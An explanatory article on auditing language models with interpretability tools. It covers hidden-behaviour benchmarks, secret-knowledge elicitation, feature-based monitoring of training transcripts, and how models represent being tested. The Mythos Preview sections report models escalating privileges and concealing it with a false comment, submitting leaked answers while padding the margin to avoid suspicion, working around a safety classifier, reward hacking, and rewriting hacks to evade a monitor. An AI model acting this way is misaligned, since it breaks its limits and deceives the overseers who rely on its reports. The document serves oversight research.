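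Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that others can repeat. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hardcoding the answers to tests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe the model. They also used two methods to stop the model from confessing, one that trained it on evasive answers and one that also penalised confessions, which gave 56 models in total.

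The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general questions through the model, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and used a language model to discard tokens whose features had no common theme. Other tools only changed how the agent could prompt the model. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text that isn't formatted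 as a conversation. The table gives the share of audits that succeeded.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
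| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. As a group, tools that read or alter activations helped only when the models were easy to audit. On models trained with documents and evasive answers, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations and evasive answers, they hardly changed the rate. Where training had also penalised confessions, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

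Features did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this bias in one of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had the SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. But it succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing their tools, so the result is not an independent test.

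The models that hardcode answers to tests have a fault much like the coding assistant's. In their case, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a useful clue. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool provides relevant evidence without improving the audit. Agents also left useful tools unused, or followed false leads from noisy ones.

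An experienced person might have learned more from that clue than a small model did, so the benchmark may understate how useful features are to human auditors. It may also overstate their usefulness, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in its activations, and a fault that develops over a long training run might be harder to see.

### Secrets that a model keeps

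Prompting also beat features in an earlier benchmark by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to obey instructions written in code, and a third to answer as if it knew the user's gender. All denied having this knowledge. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret from a conversation, with or without extra evidence.

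To decide which features to show the auditor, the researchers scored each one by

score(f) = (average value of f on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the feature's density. Suppose a feature for women's health has an average value of 4 and a density of 0.003%, while a feature for polite refusals has an average of 10 and a density of 5%. With natural logarithms, their scores are about 42 and 30. The health feature ranks higher despite its lower value, because it is rarely active on other text.

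Features improved the auditor's guesses in most settings when the models answered ordinary questions. Features taken from the model before its secret training mostly didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the improvement came from information about the secret rather than from having more text to read. Lists of tokens related to the activations worked better than feature descriptions, which were often too broad to identify a particular word.

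When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling worked much better than the features, succeeding more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. The features helped less because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, and its activations may then not represent the secret. An auditor using features to find a hidden habit should therefore give the model a task in which the habit matters. For example, the auditor should give the coding assistant a failing test rather than ask whether it hides failing tests.

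The training data also affected the comparison. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. Mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations removed much of the advantage. The published test is still easy in another respect, because the auditor sees only one exchange, and ordinary questioning over several turns might have revealed the secrets.

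### Tracking features during a training run

Nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a production model, or whether anything is. Anthropic describes the most detailed known use of features in this situation in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and then used it to search transcripts from post-training:

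1. The researchers listed concepts to look for, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being evaluated. An automated process compared pairs of texts with and without each concept to find matching features. The researchers added other features that had stood out in individual investigations.
2. They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in a transcript.
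3. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. A process based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction.
5. They read the most worrying of the remaining groups themselves.

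This threshold selects transcripts for reading and is far too low for an alarm. Suppose the researchers track 50 features and each one flags 1% of ordinary transcripts. If the features were independent, the share flagged by at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Of 10,000 ordinary transcripts, about 3,900 would reach the next step, so the sorting has to remove nearly all of those 3,900. Recording the highest value also makes long transcripts more likely to pass the threshold, for the same reason that long prompts caused false alarms in some of the Gemini probes.

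In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the grading criteria and found them while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it could not complete a web browser task with the tools it had, so it used the computer's application finder to run commands outside those tools. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active at that point. A text monitor could probably have caught both, because the actions are visible in the commands.

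A third case better supports the use of features. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for an action it represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. A text monitor could easily have passed the transcript because the result was acceptable. Finding the transcript gave Anthropic a specific bug to fix.

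Anthropic sometimes corrected problems that the features revealed, but it never used feature values directly as a training signal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states more broadly that the company does not train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning. It lists two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Filters with access to that reasoning had screened some training data from earlier models, and a technical error let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Such an error could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which is a further reason to check the activations.

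Findings from a monitor still influence training indirectly, because developers act on them. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping three sets of data apart. A problem found by a monitor becomes the basis for a small, fixed test. Researchers develop a correction against that test, using training data from a different source. They do not use the original monitor to choose between corrections, so it remains an independent check.

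### Concealment in early versions

Anthropic also used features to study transcripts that had already attracted attention. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then obscured what they had done. Anthropic examined two such sessions, both from internal use. It did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

In one session, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, but it found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and gave a plausible, harmless reason in a code comment, that this would keep later comparisons of the file tidy. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as the model wrote and ran the code, which is some evidence against that reason. But the text was also suspicious, because the model had described its approach as "sneaky".

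In the other session, the instructions prohibited the model from reading database records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without mentioning the leak and gave a wider margin of error than it needed, to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic concludes that the access was accidental. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared in the results.

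The written reasoning was enough to reveal this deception, since the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features added a reason to think that the deception began only after the search. That timing affects the repair. If the model had planned the search, the developer would want to discourage it from looking for answers, but here the more urgent task is to teach it to report accidents.

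Even when a feature for concealment is active, the model may not represent its action as wrong. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then planned a way around it. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy were active, but the activation verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considers both results accurate, interpreting the features as tracking the model's attempt to get around a check rather than a judgement that doing so was wrong.

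The SAE also missed something that the verbaliser found. When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but no feature indicated that the model was representing a grader. The verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly mentioned grading. Anthropic trusted them because they recurred over so many tokens, and suggests that the SAE may have been too small to learn the relevant feature. An auditor with only a dashboard would have had good reason to suspect that the deletion was deliberate, but no sign that grading might have played a part. Anthropic did not test whether the representation of a grader affected the model's behaviour.

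### A feature that reduces the behaviour it names

In one early session, Mythos Preview lacked credentials it needed and began searching for them in places it should have left alone. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Someone relying on the label would expect strengthening the feature to make the model search more.

When Anthropic steered the model in the direction of this feature, the searching fell sharply, and the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Steering in the opposite direction also reduced the searching, but the model continued the task by ordinary means instead of refusing. The table illustrates this pattern with invented numbers.

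| Steering along the feature | Searches for credentials | Refuses | Continues by ordinary means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Unchanged | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Increased | 10% | 85% | 5% |

A developer who measured only the searching would think the two changes had the same effect, but a user would get the work done in one case and a refusal in the other.

In some other sessions, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such features both represent the forbidden action, which can make the model more likely to take it, and carry a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal. The explicit refusals support this explanation. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are also all negative, but this is weaker evidence because even the three closest had a cosine similarity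 of only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length.

This reversal is better evidence than the one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature on Qwen. Anthropic observed the refusals well before steering made the output incoherent, whereas strong steering had damaged much of the Qwen text.

The feature could still direct a reviewer to the right part of the transcript, but it is little help in deciding how to fix the model. If the feature's average value fell during training, the model might be considering fewer unsafe actions, or it might have lost some of the warning signal that leads it to refuse. A developer could distinguish these only by testing the model's behaviour, and would have to repeat the tests on later versions because the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

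Emotion directions also had surprising effects. These directions are differences between activations on stories about different emotions, not SAE features. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete, and let the model continue under steering. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, so steering it towards calm in the hope of safer behaviour would probably have made it less safe. Directions for frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and act destructively less often, as did directions for careful characters such as a perfectionist. In unsteered transcripts, the activations also showed more positive emotion and less rigour just before destructive actions than before comparable harmless ones.

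### Whether the model represents the audit as a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the audit would then understate the risk. Auditors can search its answers for remarks about being tested, but a model can represent a conversation as a test without mentioning it in its answers.

Anthropic looked for such unspoken awareness of being tested in its automated behavioural audits, where one model invents difficult situations and plays them out with another. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario or the instructions mentioned testing. It then applied the verbaliser to the token just before each of the model's answers and checked the descriptions for signs that the model represented the exchange as a test. The descriptions showed no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, were ambiguous in 9.4% and showed awareness in 7.6%. In most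 of the turns that showed awareness, the model had not put it into words.

The problem looks larger when measured by conversation or investigation than by turn. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations, but only 7.6% of turns showed awareness of any kind. The conversation figure is more relevant if one moment of recognition can change how the model behaves for the rest of a conversation. Most investigations contained some unspoken awareness, but Anthropic notes that some end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation more openly.

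For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 coding sessions from internal use. Seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. With only seven cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5%, but even 0.5% is far below 7.6%, so the verbaliser doesn't describe everything as a test.

The cause of the difference is less clear from this comparison. The audits included a user with suicidal thoughts and a request to buy uranium, while the internal sessions were ordinary programming. Dramatic conversations may lead the verbaliser to write about safety tests because such tests often contain similar conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A better control would use real conversations about equally serious subjects.

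Anthropic also built a simple probe. Its direction was the difference between the average activations on prompts that explicitly described a situation as a test and those on prompts that described the same situation without mentioning a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Distribution shift may be one reason. The probe's training examples mentioned testing openly, while the audits were selected because their scenarios did not, so the probe may have learned to detect the mention of a test more than the model's recognition of one.

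The four examples Anthropic published had both probe scores in the top 5% and clear descriptions from the verbaliser. Agreement between two imperfect methods makes these cases more convincing. But Anthropic chose them for that agreement, so they don't show which method is right when the two disagree, which seems to happen often.

To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of the model: awareness of a test, sensitivity to being monitored, and acting differently when observed. As a control, it suppressed directions taken from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, with the largest increase in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the model still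 misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

This suggests that the audits understated some risks, but not by much. The size of the error is hard to estimate because suppressing a direction may remove more than the model's awareness that it is being tested. A model that is less sensitive to monitoring might also be less suspicious of users, which could make it more willing to help with misuse.

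### From one system card to the next

Anthropic had started to investigate this question before Mythos Preview. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppress representations of evaluation awareness and probes that look for them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was less likely than Opus 4.5 to mention that it was being tested. Further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. A developer who read only the answers might have taken the drop in mentions as an improvement.

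The system card for Opus 4.7 presents the methods from the Mythos Preview card as an established part of the assessment. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a third-party summary, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, but suppressing the model's representations of evaluation increased deception more than it had in earlier models. The internal measurement revealed a possible weakness in the audit that the transcripts alone would not have shown. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving this finding.

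Spoken and unspoken measures have continued to diverge in later models, though not always in the same direction. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside review, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned evaluation more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Data from Petri suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that spoken awareness had risen significantly and that internal representations could largely separate tests from real use. So far it has seen only modest effects on behaviour, but it considers the trend worth watching.

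For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties. It bases that conclusion on the whole assessment, which mostly tests behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have published anything comparable to the search of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. OpenAI's work on misaligned personas comes closest, but the researchers had created the faults they studied. Google DeepMind's published SAEs let others audit its open Gemma models. Either company may use features internally without saying so.

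### Objections to the case reports

Anthropic's cases may look more convincing than they are because researchers chose which features to show. In the Gemma SAE described earlier, an average of 121 features are active on each token, or about 121,000 active values in a 1,000-token session. Someone who already knows that a model cheated can probably find a few with fitting labels. The pipeline for training transcripts is less open to this objection because Anthropic chose most of the concepts beforehand. The comparison of destructive actions with similar harmless ones also weakens the objection. There is no such comparison for the two cover-ups, but no worrying features appeared during the accidental search, which suggests that suspicious labels were not available at every point.

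Another objection is that Claude models take part in most stages of the assessment. A Claude-based process sorted the flagged transcripts, and the verbaliser was an earlier version of Mythos Preview. According to longform.social, Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the Opus 4.7 alignment section. The model's comments mentioned time pressure, open questions about evaluation awareness and thinner evidence from internal use, and Anthropic broadly agreed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement between models from one family may reflect shared assumptions. For example, if Claude models tend to excuse the same kind of shortcut, the sorting step might discard the transcripts that matter most. The paper adds that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, though this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

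Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Cywiński and colleagues note that external auditors can generally prompt a model before release but not read its activations. Researchers can repeat the methods on open models, as in the benchmarks, but that doesn't test whether the features in Mythos Preview had the right labels or whether other researchers would have picked the same transcripts.

The most serious gap is the lack of a miss rate. The published transcripts are cases that the features found, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many similar cases they missed or compare them with what a text monitor would have caught. Such a test is feasible, because Anthropic ran one on a key part of its separate monitor for reinforcement learning. The monitor detected about 90% of known examples of reward hacking often enough to count as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview rewrote detected examples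 over up to ten rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that level.

Running the feature pipeline on the same examples would show whether it catches any of the remaining 10%. Some of those are promising candidates for it, such as cases where a model completes only the part of a task that the grader checks, because each visible step can look like honest work. Until somebody does this, the case for features in training rests on examples like the emptied files. Anthropic describes the interpretability work on its recent models as limited investigation that adds some reassurance. It bases its judgement that the risk is very low mainly on monitoring, tests of behaviour and experience with earlier models.
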